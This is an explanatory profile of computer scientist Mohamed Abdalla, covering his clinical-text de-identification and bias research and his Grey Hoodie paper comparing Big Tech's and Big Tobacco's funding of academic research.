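# Mohamed Abdalla: his career, his health-data research and his work on industry influence over AI research

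## Who is Mohamed Abdalla, and where has he worked?

Mohamed Abdalla is a Canadian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence in medicine. He earned his degrees at the University of Toronto and is now an assistant professor in the Department of Medicine at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. Most of his research is on medical records and hospital software, particularly the gap between AI tools that do well in academic papers and those that doctors can use.

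Abdalla is more widely known for "The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the Threat on Academic Integrity", which he published with his brother Moustafa in 2021. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. WIRED, VentureBeat and Fast Company covered it, according to his page at the University of Toronto. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the brothers' comparison of the two industries.

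Abdalla developed his medical research and his work on corporate funding at the same time. In 2020, while still a doctoral student, he published two papers on the privacy of medical text and presented an early version of the Grey Hoodie paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

His main field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that makes computers analyse and produce human language, as translation software and chatbots do. In hospitals, much of this language is in clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write in a patient's record. These notes may be the only record of a doctor's reasoning, but hospitals are reluctant to share them because they contain names and other details that could identify a patient. In his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Clinical De-identification*, Abdalla (2022) described the notes' restricted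 availability as a bottleneck for machine learning in clinics.

"Big Tech" means the largest technology companies. There is no official list, but most people include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta (Facebook's parent company). Each study chooses its own list, and a study with a longer list tends to find more company funding. "Industry" also includes start-ups. The big firms matter to AI researchers largely because they have more computing power, data and talent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes this advantage. A university group that is short of any of these may well ask a company for help.

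A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. The term need not be an accusation, though people tend to hear it as one. A scientist can take a company's grant and still judge the company's products fairly, but the conflict still exists because outsiders cannot easily check. The usual remedy is disclosure, which makes the conflict public but does not remove it.

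*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises an article on AI policy by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues because five of its seventeen authors did not disclose their company affiliations in it. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. Future AI rules might affect all of these firms. The criticism would hold even if everything in the article were correct. Abdalla has an industry tie too, a past internship at Google.

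### Student years in Toronto

Abdalla has bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science, all from Toronto, according to the French version of his biography at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. He seems to have done his master's around 2017. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the federal agency that funds much of Canada's university science, gave him a $17,500 master's scholarship in August 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records.

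He won it for a project on using word embeddings to correct for differences between languages. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. "Doctor" and "physician" get similar numbers, for instance, so a program can treat them as near-synonyms even though nobody has labeled them that way.

By then he was already publishing with both of his future doctoral supervisors. He wrote a 2017 paper with Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist, on detecting sentiment across languages without good translations. That year he also wrote a paper on rhetorical structure and Alzheimer's disease with Hirst and Frank Rudzicz, who applies language and speech technology to health.

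In 2019 he won a Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarship, a federal award for doctoral students. It paid $50,000 a year for up to three years, and 166 students across the country received one in that round (Wolfe, 2019, *Western celebrates naming of Vanier Scholars*). Selectors weighed academic record, research potential and leadership equally, according to the University of Ottawa's *Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarships* page. The scheme has since closed. His CIFAR biography lists a second federal doctoral award from 2019, the Canada Graduate Scholarship.

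The proposal that won Abdalla the Vanier had no obvious connection with medicine. Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarships' *Vanier Scholars 2019* gives its title as "Improving Question Answering Systems by Reasoning About Context". The thesis he finished in 2022 is about how to remove identifying details from clinical notes so that other people can safely use them. This was not a big change of direction, since in 2019 he had also co-written a survey of word embeddings for clinical data.

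As a student he held affiliations with three bodies outside his department, which his older student page at the University of Toronto lists together:

- The Vector Institute is an AI research institute in Toronto. It paid for part of his doctoral work and supplied some of the computing.
- ICES, formerly the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences, holds health records from Ontario's public health system and lets approved researchers study them. Abdalla used its data in the thesis.
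- The Centre for Ethics is a University of Toronto centre that hosts fellows from undergraduates to visiting faculty and runs public lectures and workshops.

Abdalla used the Centre for Ethics to try out ideas from both sides of his work. In one talk there, described on the University of Toronto's *Ethics of AI in Context Talk* page, he argued that most mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm cover only the binary case, which is often too simple for a clinic. Researchers therefore have to extend the definitions, he said, and can do so in several ways. On 9 October 2020 he gave an online talk about the Grey Hoodie project. The announcement, Centre for Ethics' *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), included a call for universities to discuss whether, and on what conditions, they should take Big Tech's money.

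The thesis committee was also weighted towards health. Its members included Liisa Jaakkimainen, who has worked with Abdalla on Ontario health records, and the external examiner was Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymizing health data.

### Trillium, then Alberta

After his time in Toronto's computer science department, Abdalla became an assistant scientist at the Institute for Better Health, the research arm of Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, just west of Toronto. He led research in its AI Deployment and Evaluation (AIDE) Lab as one of the lab's principal investigators. According to his institute profile, the lab's purpose is the safe and ethical use of machine learning on clinical, operational and population health problems, with real-world data.

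The job brought his work closer to patient care. His student papers had mostly dealt with text and what a language model might reveal about the people in it. His papers from the Trillium period include a usability test of an AI tool for reading chest X-rays and a study of errors in the labels that hospitals attach to their images. Both deal with problems that arise when somebody tries to install a model in a hospital.

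Abdalla, a computer scientist, no longer works at the Trillium institute, though it still has a page for him. His main appointment is now in the University of Alberta's Faculty of Medicine & Dentistry, according to the university's directory. He is also an adjunct in computing science, a secondary appointment that includes a computing course in which a student works one-to-one with an instructor.

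In April 2025 Abdalla became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chair is a research grant with a title, and its holder continues to work for a university. CIFAR runs the programme as part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government has funded since 2017. Each chair belongs to one of three national institutes: Vector, Mila in Montreal, or Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. Abdalla's is at Amii, where he is also a fellow. According to CIFAR (2026), the programme supported 143 chairs by May 2026.

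The money runs for five years. At the start of the term, Abdalla told Brooks (2025), in *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem*, that he wanted to use it to help Alberta Health Services, the province's public health body, make better use of AI. He planned to support clinicians and researchers who want to apply existing techniques, and to invent new methods for problems that arise when hospitals deploy AI. Amii (2025) announced the appointment in similar terms and mentioned his earlier work with hospitals and health systems in Canada and abroad.

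He still had the Amii fellowship a year later. On 20 May 2026 the institute opened a Health Innovation Lab, a three-year, $10 million project with the Government of Alberta that aims to get AI research into clinical use. Amii (2026) named Abdalla among the experts behind its health work and described his focus as finding and reducing the risks of AI in clinics, but did not announce a new post for him.

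Abdalla is known for his work on industry influence over AI research, so it is fair to ask who has funded his own. The awards he names are mostly public. Federal and provincial scholarships supported his doctorate, with further money from Vector, and the chairs programme is federal. CIFAR also accepts support from corporations, alongside governments, foundations and individuals, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026). This is very different from a company giving Abdalla a grant, but it illustrates how hard it is for AI researchers to find funders that take no business money.

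### The people he works with

Hirst and Rudzicz supervised Abdalla's doctorate and co-wrote much of his early health research, including both 2020 papers on word embeddings and patient privacy. Neither co-wrote the Grey Hoodie paper, though Rudzicz has published with Abdalla so often that a reader could easily assume he did.

Mohamed Abdalla wrote the Grey Hoodie paper with his brother, Moustafa. Moustafa had paused his studies at Harvard Medical School to take a doctorate at Oxford, where, according to the University of Oxford's *Moustafa Abdalla* page, he worked on statistical genetics and drug development, among other things. He had completed the doctorate by 2020. He also co-authored both privacy papers in Mohamed's health research, including *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues). In his thesis acknowledgements, Mohamed thanks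 Moustafa and several other collaborators for technical help and detailed discussions.

A paper by "Abdalla M" is not necessarily Mohamed's, because medical journals and databases often shorten both his name and his brother Moustafa's that way. Some papers list two authors as "Abdalla M", including papers on breast tumours and diabetic kidney disease that appear on Mohamed's student page. The genetics in those papers is much closer to Moustafa's training, but the initials alone don't show which brother led the research.

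Among Abdalla's other health collaborators, Jaakkimainen co-wrote a study that used machine learning on doctors' referral notes to estimate waiting times for specialists, and another on finding people with eczema in Ontario's health databases. Benjamin Fine co-wrote all four medical-imaging papers on Abdalla's current list. Abdalla had a supporting role in "Hurtful Words", a 2020 study of bias in clinical word embeddings. Haoran Zhang and Amy Lu shared first authorship, and Marzyeh Ghassemi was the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field.

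Abdalla did his later research on industry with a different group of co-authors, most of them from NLP. Saif Mohammad had already worked with him and Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla on a collection of sentence pairs ranked by how closely their meanings are related, which became part of the thesis. Abdalla was the first author of "The Elephant in the Room", a 2023 study of Big Tech's presence in NLP research, written with Mohammad, Jan Philip Wahle, Terry Ruas and three others. He was the second author of "Collaboration or Corporate Capture?", a 2024 follow-up on how far NLP researchers depend on what companies produce, led by Will Aitken and co-written with Karen Rudie and Catherine Stinson.

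## What has his research on medical text and clinical AI found?

Abdalla's doctoral research dealt with the names, dates and addresses that hospitals must remove from clinical notes before sharing the notes with researchers. United States privacy law lists 18 kinds of identifier. Hospitals with millions of notes need software to find these identifiers, and the software misses some.

The tools available at the time reportedly found between 90% and 99% of sensitive details such as names. In *Using word embeddings to improve the privacy of clinical notes*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these figures often came from small test sets. People are not reliably better. In a 2004 experiment cited in Abdalla's thesis, a trained reader working alone caught 81% of identifiers on average, and three readers together caught 98%. Even at 98%, thousands of identifiers would remain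 in a collection of 400,000 notes.

He argues that better software would not fully solve this, because a tool can pass every test and still miss a name in the next note. People also disagree about what the tool should look for. Occupation is not among the 18 identifiers listed in US health privacy rules, but it may be enough to identify a school principal in a small town, even in a note without a name.

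The danger from a missed name depends on what the software does with the names it finds. If it deletes them or replaces them with a tag such as NAME, a missed name is easy to spot because it is the only name left. If it replaces them with fake names, the missed one looks like another fake. Abdalla took this second approach much further.

### Replacing every word

His method replaces every word in a note, whether or not the word looks sensitive. In the thesis he calls it RaNNA, short for Random Nearest Neighbour Anonymization. It has three steps:

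1. The software trains a word embedding on the notes themselves. In the main experiment each word got a list of 100 numbers.
2. For each word, the software finds the nearest neighbours, which are the N other words with the most similar numbers.
3. It picks one of these neighbours at random and writes it in place of the original word.

A larger N both hides and distorts more. The team tried N values of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and also let N vary from word to word between 3 and 14.

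Here is an invented example, with invented neighbours and N set to 3. The original note reads "margaret chen has severe asthma".

| Original word | Nearest neighbours | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| margaret | dorothy, helen, joan | helen |
| chen | wong, patel, murphy | murphy |
| has | had, have, reports | had |
| severe | moderate, sever, marked | moderate |
| asthma | astma, copd, bronchitis | copd |

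The new note, one of 243 possible versions, reads "helen murphy had moderate copd" (COPD is a chronic lung disease). An ordinary tool that missed "margaret" would have left her name in her own note. RaNNA can't leave it there, because a word is never on its own list of neighbours. "Margaret" may still appear in somebody else's note as a replacement, so a reader who sees a name in a note learns very little from it.

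A program that only has to separate lung disease from heart disease would still classify the new note correctly, but a doctor could not use the note because it now describes a milder form of a different illness. Real output is also much harder to read than this example. In the team's own made-up note, with N set to 7, "fifty year old" became "thirteen decade monthoid". The misspellings come from the original notes, which doctors often type in a hurry.

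### How useful are the scrambled notes?

To test whether the method made embeddings less accurate, Abdalla and colleagues scrambled about 9 million consultation notes on more than 540,000 Ontario patients. They trained a new embedding on the scrambled notes and compared its similarity scores for pairs of medical terms with ratings by doctors and medical coders. On the longest list, with 566 pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.49 before scrambling and 0.48 or 0.49 afterwards (1 would be perfect agreement). These correlations are modest, but embeddings trained on news articles and published medical papers did worse. Results on shorter lists were less stable. After one poor score, the team repeated the experiment five times and attributed the score to chance.

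They also trained programs to classify the scrambled notes. The thesis reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. With N at 9, the best score for sorting 2.6 million Ontario notes into ten diagnoses fell from 78 to 76.3. For discharge notes in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the best score fell from 77.2 to 75.

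Abdalla expected film reviews to be harder because "good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so they are often neighbours and the method may swap them. The best score on the reviews fell from 91.2 to about 84.

The clinical results are good, but the sorting was fairly easy. The ten Ontario diagnoses were all common, and most, such as diabetes, anxiety and colds, were very different from each other. Abdalla left rare and closely related conditions for later research. In the made-up note, hepatitis C turned into hepatitis B, which would ruin a study that had to tell them apart.

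He recommended the method for pilot projects only. An outside group could test an idea on scrambled notes, and if it worked, the hospital could repeat the work on the real ones. He also warned against using the method on small collections of notes.

### How safe are they?

In 2020 the team wrote that the method guaranteed the security of all private information in the notes. This is true in the narrow sense that no word stays in its original place, but that doesn't establish whether an attacker could reverse the process. Abdalla was much more cautious about that possibility in his thesis two years later.

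He found that 13% of the replacement words could stand for only one original word, so anyone who obtained the lists of neighbours could reverse those replacements at once. He fixed this by allowing a replacement only if enough other words could also be replaced by it. With N varying between 3 and 14, every replacement then had at least seven possible originals.

Recovering the original words is harder for an attacker who has only the scrambled notes. Abdalla simulated an attacker who trains a new embedding on those notes and looks for the word that most often neighbours the replacements. This attacker guessed the original word correctly 4.82% of the time.

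He then estimated the chance that a hypothetical release of 1,500 notes would expose at least one patient's name. The columns show how many names the hospital's ordinary search tool finds.

| Method | Tool finds 98% | Tool finds 90% | Tool finds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the names found | 2.6% | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| Put in fake names | 0.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| RaNNA alone | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
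| Fake names, then RaNNA | 0.009% | 0.035% | 0.068% |

Used alone, RaNNA is less safe than fake names if the tool that searches for names is very good, but safer if the tool is mediocre. Mediocre tools may well be the norm, since Abdalla cites research in which the share of names that tools found fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on a new set of notes. Using both methods together is by far the safest choice.

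The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because Abdalla had to assume several of the inputs, including that an attacker could rebuild 70% of the lists of neighbours. The sharp jump in the second row is also partly due to a rule in the calculation, which treats fake names as hiding none of the missed names once the tool finds fewer than 90% of names.

### What can leak from an embedding?

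In the 2020 companion paper, *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, Abdalla and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract patients' details from word embeddings made from clinical notes. Around 2019, researchers had begun to publish such embeddings without the notes. This looks safe because an embedding is only an unordered list of words with numbers attached.

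Abdalla's team used 400,000 consultation notes from ICES, which had already replaced the patients' real names with fake ones. The team treated the fake names as real and deleted 99% of them, as a good removal tool would. This left 1,054 separate first names and surnames, from 650 full names. They then trained word embeddings on the notes, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and paired the names whose numbers were most similar. Of the 600 closest pairs, up to 411 (68.5%) were the full names of people in the notes. With more than 170,000 possible pairs, 600 random ones would have included a handful of full names at most.

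The number of names recovered depended heavily on the settings. When the embedding was trained using only one word of context on either side, the best technique recovered just 51 names.

Diagnoses were much harder to recover, though the embeddings did contain some information about them. With one type of embedding, 70% of patients' names were at a measurably different distance from their own diagnoses than from other people's. Oddly, their own diagnoses were farther away, which the team could explain only tentatively. An attacker who used this pattern to guess a diagnosis was right on the first try at most 8% of the time. The attack beat always guessing the most common diagnosis in only 51% to 62% of trials.

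The overall risk was therefore small. The team estimated that up to 0.6% of patients in a collection might have their full names exposed, and up to 0.15% might have a name linked to a diagnosis. The attacker would also have to pick out the missed names from a very long list of words. The team recommended replacing names with fake ones rather than deleting them, but had not yet tested how much safer this would make an embedding.

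Notes can also identify the doctors and nurses who wrote them, and an attacker who knows the doctor has a much shorter list of possible patients. In the thesis, Abdalla trained simple programs to recognise authors by habits such as writing "wk" for "week". For physicians' notes, one version was right about 74% of the time when it named an author, even though he compared only people with the same role and type of note. Neither deleting identifiers nor using RaNNA prevented the programs from recognising authors.

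All of this research came just before large language models became dominant in the field. Both 2020 papers used embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. In newer models, a word's numbers depend on the sentence it appears in, and Abdalla wrote in 2022 that a risk analysis for those models would be a research project of its own. Researchers now use large language models to find identifiers and to write synthetic notes, which are far easier to read than RaNNA's output. Tools that search for identifiers can still miss a name, so his argument for a second layer of protection still applies.

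### Bias, billing codes and referrals

A model that protects patients' names may still work better for some patients than for others. In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues, including Abdalla, studied this problem in BERT, an early example of the newer kind of language model. They trained it on the Boston intensive-care notes and tested it on 57 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital or had kidney disease.

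In 13 of the 57 tasks, the model caught a significantly different share of true cases in men and in women. Eight of these gaps favoured men. About three gaps would be expected by chance alone. Gaps by insurance were more common. In 33 tasks, the model did significantly better or worse for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, and usually better. The team then trained a version meant to ignore gender, but it still had nine gender gaps, and a separate program could extract gender information from it.

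The most disturbing example in the paper comes from SciBERT, the model Zhang and colleagues started from, which was trained on scientific papers but not on these clinical notes. When they had it complete a sentence about where a violent patient was sent, it filled in "hospital" for white patients and "prison" for Black patients. So the clinical notes cannot be the only source of such bias.

*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) compared a clinical version of BERT with an older, fixed embedding. Both had gender bias in the terms for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits, and the older embedding had more.

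Ontario could measure how long patients waited for a procedure after they saw a specialist, but not how long they waited to see the specialist. Family doctors' referral notes often lacked a reliable label for the type of specialist, and adding one by hand was slow and expensive. In *Predicting the target specialty of referral notes to estimate per-specialty wait times*, Abdalla, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a program to identify the specialty from the words in the note.

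The team used about 16,800 patients who had exactly one referral and one specialist visit in 2015, so that it could safely match each referral to its visit. The program was a simple logistic regression on word counts, partly so that clinics with little computing power could copy it. It was accurate enough for nine specialties. For ear, nose and throat referrals, 98% of the notes it picked out were correct, but it found only 42% of all such referrals. The team chose this trade-off because wrong labels would spoil the waiting-time estimates. The trade-off works well as long as the referrals the program finds have typical waiting times.

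The team could compare 2008 with 2015 for six specialties. Waits rose substantially in two, rose slightly in three and fell substantially in one.

### From the laboratory to the X-ray department

The referral study and "Hurtful Words" both used billing records as the correct answers, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that these might contain errors or biases. Abdalla later studied this problem in radiology. His 2023 paper with Benjamin Fine, "Hurdles to AI Deployment", examines noise in "gold" labels, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a model. If the label on an X-ray is wrong, a model that reads the image correctly will be scored as wrong. The paper also covers noise in schemas, the sets of categories that the labels come from.

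His University of Toronto publication list includes two further studies of what can go wrong when a model is used outside the laboratory. "The Subgroup Imperative" (2023), with Monish Ahluwalia as first author, examines gaps in how well chest X-ray models generalize to different patients, hospital settings and diseases. A model with a good average score can still do badly for one of these groups.

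The other is a 2024 study of data drift in medical images, with Ali Kore as first author. Data drift means that the images a hospital feeds into a model gradually stop resembling the ones the model was trained on, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or sees different patients. Kore and colleagues tested ways of detecting this on real hospital images. The fourth and last authors are both listed as "Abdalla M".

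### Medical journals as data

With Moustafa and other co-authors, Abdalla has also used text analysis to study medical journals. In 2022 they published two papers on the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two of the most influential. One came with an online tool, the Medical N-Gram Viewer, for looking up words and phrases in the journals. The other was about authorship, and its title gives the result as "under-representation and stagnation" of female, Black and Hispanic authors.

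In 2023 Abdalla and his co-authors studied what happens to medical research after publication. In one paper, they traced 37,050 studies into medical practice, about 1.5% of the 2.4 million published in 18 specialties between 2011 and 2020. Many studies are early steps that nobody expects to change a doctor's decisions directly, so a low share is not necessarily a failure. In a second paper, on surgery, they modelled how 5,760 clinical studies came into use in five specialties.

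According to AMS's *The tides of trust*, Abdalla won a 2025 History of Healthcare Project Grant for his latest history project, a study of how Canadian and American medical journals have written about trust, professionalism and accountability since 1900. His team plans to digitize more than a century of publications with tools based on large language models, then compare changes in the language with changes in society and policy. The team will also build a public website, much like the 2022 viewer, where other researchers can look up how often a word or phrase appeared over time.

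AMS, the Canadian organisation that awarded the grant, hopes the work will help rebuild public trust in medicine, which it says has fallen enough to affect vaccination. Journals are an indirect source on public trust because they record what doctors wrote about it, and patients may have felt quite differently.

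## How did he come to study Big Tech's money, and what does he argue?

Abdalla's doubts about Big Tech began at Google, where he interned in the summer of 2017. Donald Trump had won the US presidency the previous November, and at monthly company-wide meetings some employees asked whether Google's algorithm was biased against conservative news outlets. In *The paper has been very divisive*, a New Statesman interview (Williams, 2021), Abdalla said he didn't think so but felt bad for the people asking. He said they got little respect, and he saw "clear censorship" of the questions. Executives passed the hardest ones to lawyers, which he took to mean they wanted to avoid blame.

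He liked his team and did not think Google had a malicious plan. But it bothered him that some colleagues seemed to think they had a right, or even a duty, to make political decisions for the public. He objected even when he agreed with the result, because later leaders could use the same power differently. He later took much the same view of research funding, blaming the system and mostly not the people in it.

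He also had colleagues in tobacco policy. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), he said they would be hurt if he let listeners think the tobacco industry had stopped funding research. In the Grey Hoodie paper, he and Moustafa thank Raglan Maddox, who co-wrote a 2020 journal article about Philip Morris International's Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.

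Imperial Tobacco used to fund the annual conference of the University of Toronto's law faculty. The company stopped after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A former president of the university was also a director of Imasco, a large tobacco company. Abdalla said he had no proof that such connections changed what the university did.

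Abdalla had a grant from the university's Centre for Ethics by September 2020, when the brothers posted the first version of the paper. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a secret tobacco-industry programme that began in the 1980s, according to VentureBeat. Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla explained that computer scientists are more likely to wear grey hoodies than white coats.

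### What did tobacco companies get for their money?

In 1954, as the public learned of research linking smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health before every other consideration. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for independent research. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

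The brothers accept that much of this research was good. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health.

From histories of the industry, the brothers identified four purposes that funding universities served. They then looked for similar behaviour by technology companies.

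| Purpose | Tobacco example | Technology example |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | In a 1990 trial, lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had funded | In 2019 Google advertised that it had released more than 75 papers on responsible AI |
| Influence universities' events and decisions | Companies sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke, which were skewed and of lower quality than others | Google planned and sponsored a conference to shift the debate on antitrust law, and invited a "token" critic |
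| Influence what scientists study | The industry funded research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer | Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research |
| Find sympathetic academics | Project Whitecoat | Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund |

The tobacco examples are much better documented, because lawsuits made the companies' internal papers public. For technology, the brothers had to rely on leaks, journalism and public statements, and some of their examples are weak, such as Schmidt's foundation, which is not part of Google.

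In another of Abdalla's examples, a professor whose research Google had indirectly funded criticised the antitrust case against the company, then joined the US Federal Trade Commission, which dropped the case. Abdalla called this example "quite weak" and said he had no proof that the money affected the professor's views or the commission's decision.

The brothers also compared the tobacco council with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Its members include charities and universities, but one participant complained that they had no power. The human rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Terah Lyons, the partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing large companies takes time.

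### Influence without a plot

Abdalla mainly argues that company money can bias research even if nobody intends it to. Even a panel of sincere scientists awarding a company's grants will tend to prefer proposals that share the company's assumptions, he argues, because people seldom rise high in a company unless they share its outlook. Academics need grants to get hired and to win tenure, so they see which proposals succeed and adjust their own, and the range of research questions narrows with each round of grants.

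One such assumption is that social problems have technical solutions. The brothers give the example of a privacy workshop that Google researchers organised, which dealt more with keeping data safe from attackers than with privacy as a human right. Both are worth studying, and Abdalla's own research on clinical notes is mostly about keeping data safe. He worries that a company will pay for research on security and leave the question of rights to somebody else.

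He thinks internships and student funding have a similar effect, because young researchers absorb a company's ideas about ethics before they form their own. When nearly everyone in a field has spent time at or been paid by the same few companies, he expects some of them to adopt the companies' views without noticing, though he does not believe that a Microsoft scholarship determines what a professor thinks twenty years later. He later told ITPro Today, for an article on the cost of AI research, that industry grants often pay for PhD students.

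He argues that politicians then get a distorted picture. They typically consult industry, academics and the public. If the academics lean towards industry, two of the three groups are on the companies' side, and a busy politician may mistake this for independent agreement.

Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who co-founded the group Black in AI, made a similar argument at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020. She said that one person might manage to keep funding separate from research, but that when many people take money from the same source, the whole community shifts towards work that serves the funder.

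This is plausible, and the brothers cite research from other fields in which industry funding did affect results, but they did not show that it had done so in AI. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that nobody could compare sponsored and unsponsored AI events, as had been done for tobacco, because every AI event had Big Tech sponsors. Researchers could still compare papers by academics with and without company grants, but the brothers only counted academics' ties to companies.

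### From "is distorting" to "can distort"

The brothers became more careful as they revised the paper. In the summary of the September 2020 preprint, they wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia to suit its needs, and that they would demonstrate its influence "in a rigorous manner". In the April 2021 version, they changed the first phrase to "can actively distort" and dropped the claim of rigour. They added that they were not accusing the companies of trying to influence academia, because they could not prove it.

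In 2020 they had written that their figures showed a "perceived, if not intended" conflict of interest, but in 2021 they strengthened this to "clear". This is consistent with the disclaimer, since a conflict of interest doesn't require bad intentions. The title is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer, because they still said it referred to "the buying out of technical academics".

In December 2020, between the two versions, Reuters reported on the "positive tone" documents, which also showed that Google's researchers had to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. The same month, Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, said the company had fired her after she resisted efforts to suppress her research. Abdalla told Williams that events had turned a theoretical paper into a practical one.

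Both cases are about Google's control over its own employees, though, and a professor with a Google grant has far more freedom. The brothers suggested that Google might vet its grants in a similar way, but had no evidence of it. A document leaked in October 2020 is more relevant to universities. According to Williams, it showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against European proposals to increase competition in online advertising.

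### How did other researchers react?

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the paper. Abdalla told The Register in *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021) that all the reviewers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, gave it the lowest possible score. At the conference that published it, two of the three reviewers gave it the highest score and the third gave it a score just below that. Williams also reports that academics at another conference rejected it as "conspiratorial".

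The brothers had criticised FAccT, among other conferences, for taking Big Tech money every year. The reviewers may have given low scores because they found the tobacco comparison unfair, so the scores are not clear evidence for the brothers' argument.

By April 2021, the only professors who had directly told Abdalla they agreed with him were his supervisors and Max Tegmark of MIT. Others had supported the paper on social media, and he suspected that some were wary of speaking up. Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, told The Register that the comparison was provocative but had some merit. He was most struck by how both industries used uncertainty. Tobacco companies had asked who really knew whether smoking caused cancer, and Pasquale heard academics say much the same about the harms of online platforms.

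Google replied that it had given more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years, and that several of its programmes gave academics unrestricted funding. This reply answers the suggestion that the company dictates results, but it doesn't address Abdalla's argument about who gets chosen for funding.

The comparison was still in use in 2023, when Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* applied it to lobbying over AI. Abdalla's current profile at Amii lists related interests in AI ethics and bibliometrics, the study of research by counting papers and citations.

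### Don't researchers know who pays them?

Will Knight's 2020 WIRED article on the paper included criticisms that Abdalla said he had covered in the podcast. A common criticism was that researchers know who pays them and can allow for it. Critics added that some company researchers openly criticise their employers' technology. Abdalla replied that knowing about a bias does not remove it. It seemed to him that only computer science tolerates a conflict of interest because somebody has disclosed it.

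He prefers sequestration, which means removing or sharply limiting financial ties between an industry and the people who study it. The brothers took the term from a 2019 article by Daniel Goldberg in *Public Health Ethics*.

Disclosure of financial conflicts has become more common. NeurIPS first required it from authors in 2020, according to VentureBeat. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers ties to companies with an interest in language models, including past and present funding, free computing, jobs, shares and relatives who work there. Authors must list these ties whether or not they think any of them affected the research, but readers still have to guess what difference the ties made.

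Abdalla's own disclosures show how hard sequestration would be. In the preprint he listed his Google internship, relatives who had worked for Big Tech, and his funding from the Vector Institute, which got about a third of its money from industry. He did this so that no one could use these facts to discredit the paper later. The published version leaves out the relatives but keeps the rest. The brothers also criticised Vector for saying little about ethical problems that its corporate funders cause. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that he could not claim to be a "clean slate", because repeated exposure might have influenced him too.

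Other academics told the brothers that peer review would catch any bias. The brothers answered that researchers in medicine and public health also had peer review but did not consider it a solution to tobacco money. Reviewers can find mistakes in the papers they receive, but they don't see studies that nobody proposed because nobody would fund them.

### Is tobacco a fair comparison?

Even in the preprint, the brothers conceded that people largely regard Big Tech as having done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. In the published version they added that technology's harms, such as a recommendation algorithm's damage to democracy, are harder to establish than a death from smoking. Sometimes the company only supplies a tool, such as facial recognition, and the police decide how to use it.

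Researchers who study AI may also need a company's permission to examine its systems, so even a critic can have a conflict of interest. The brothers think legislation could force companies to give independent academics access.

The brothers kept the tobacco comparison partly because it was provocative. Early readers had been defensive and could not see how funding would sway research. When the brothers mentioned tobacco first, readers engaged more critically. This may be good teaching, but the case against technology companies has to rest on evidence about them, not on a gut reaction against tobacco companies. The comparison is most useful as a guide to what to look for.

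### What would he change?

Abdalla does not ask individual researchers to refuse company money. He argues that if the most public-spirited ones did, they would lose jobs and promotions to people with fewer scruples, and the companies would face less criticism. He told Williams that whoever acts first is likely to suffer most. Abebe, by contrast, said she would refuse Google's money, though she also called on more senior academics to speak up.

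He therefore wants changes that apply to everybody. In the paper, the brothers ask all researchers to publish their complete funding and past affiliations online. The lack of such records was the biggest obstacle to their own study. They also want each university to publish a position on whether companies may fund researchers directly. A university might decide, for example, that companies can give money to a department or a national funding body but not to a particular professor. Abdalla hopes universities will think harder about the risks if they have to defend a policy in public.

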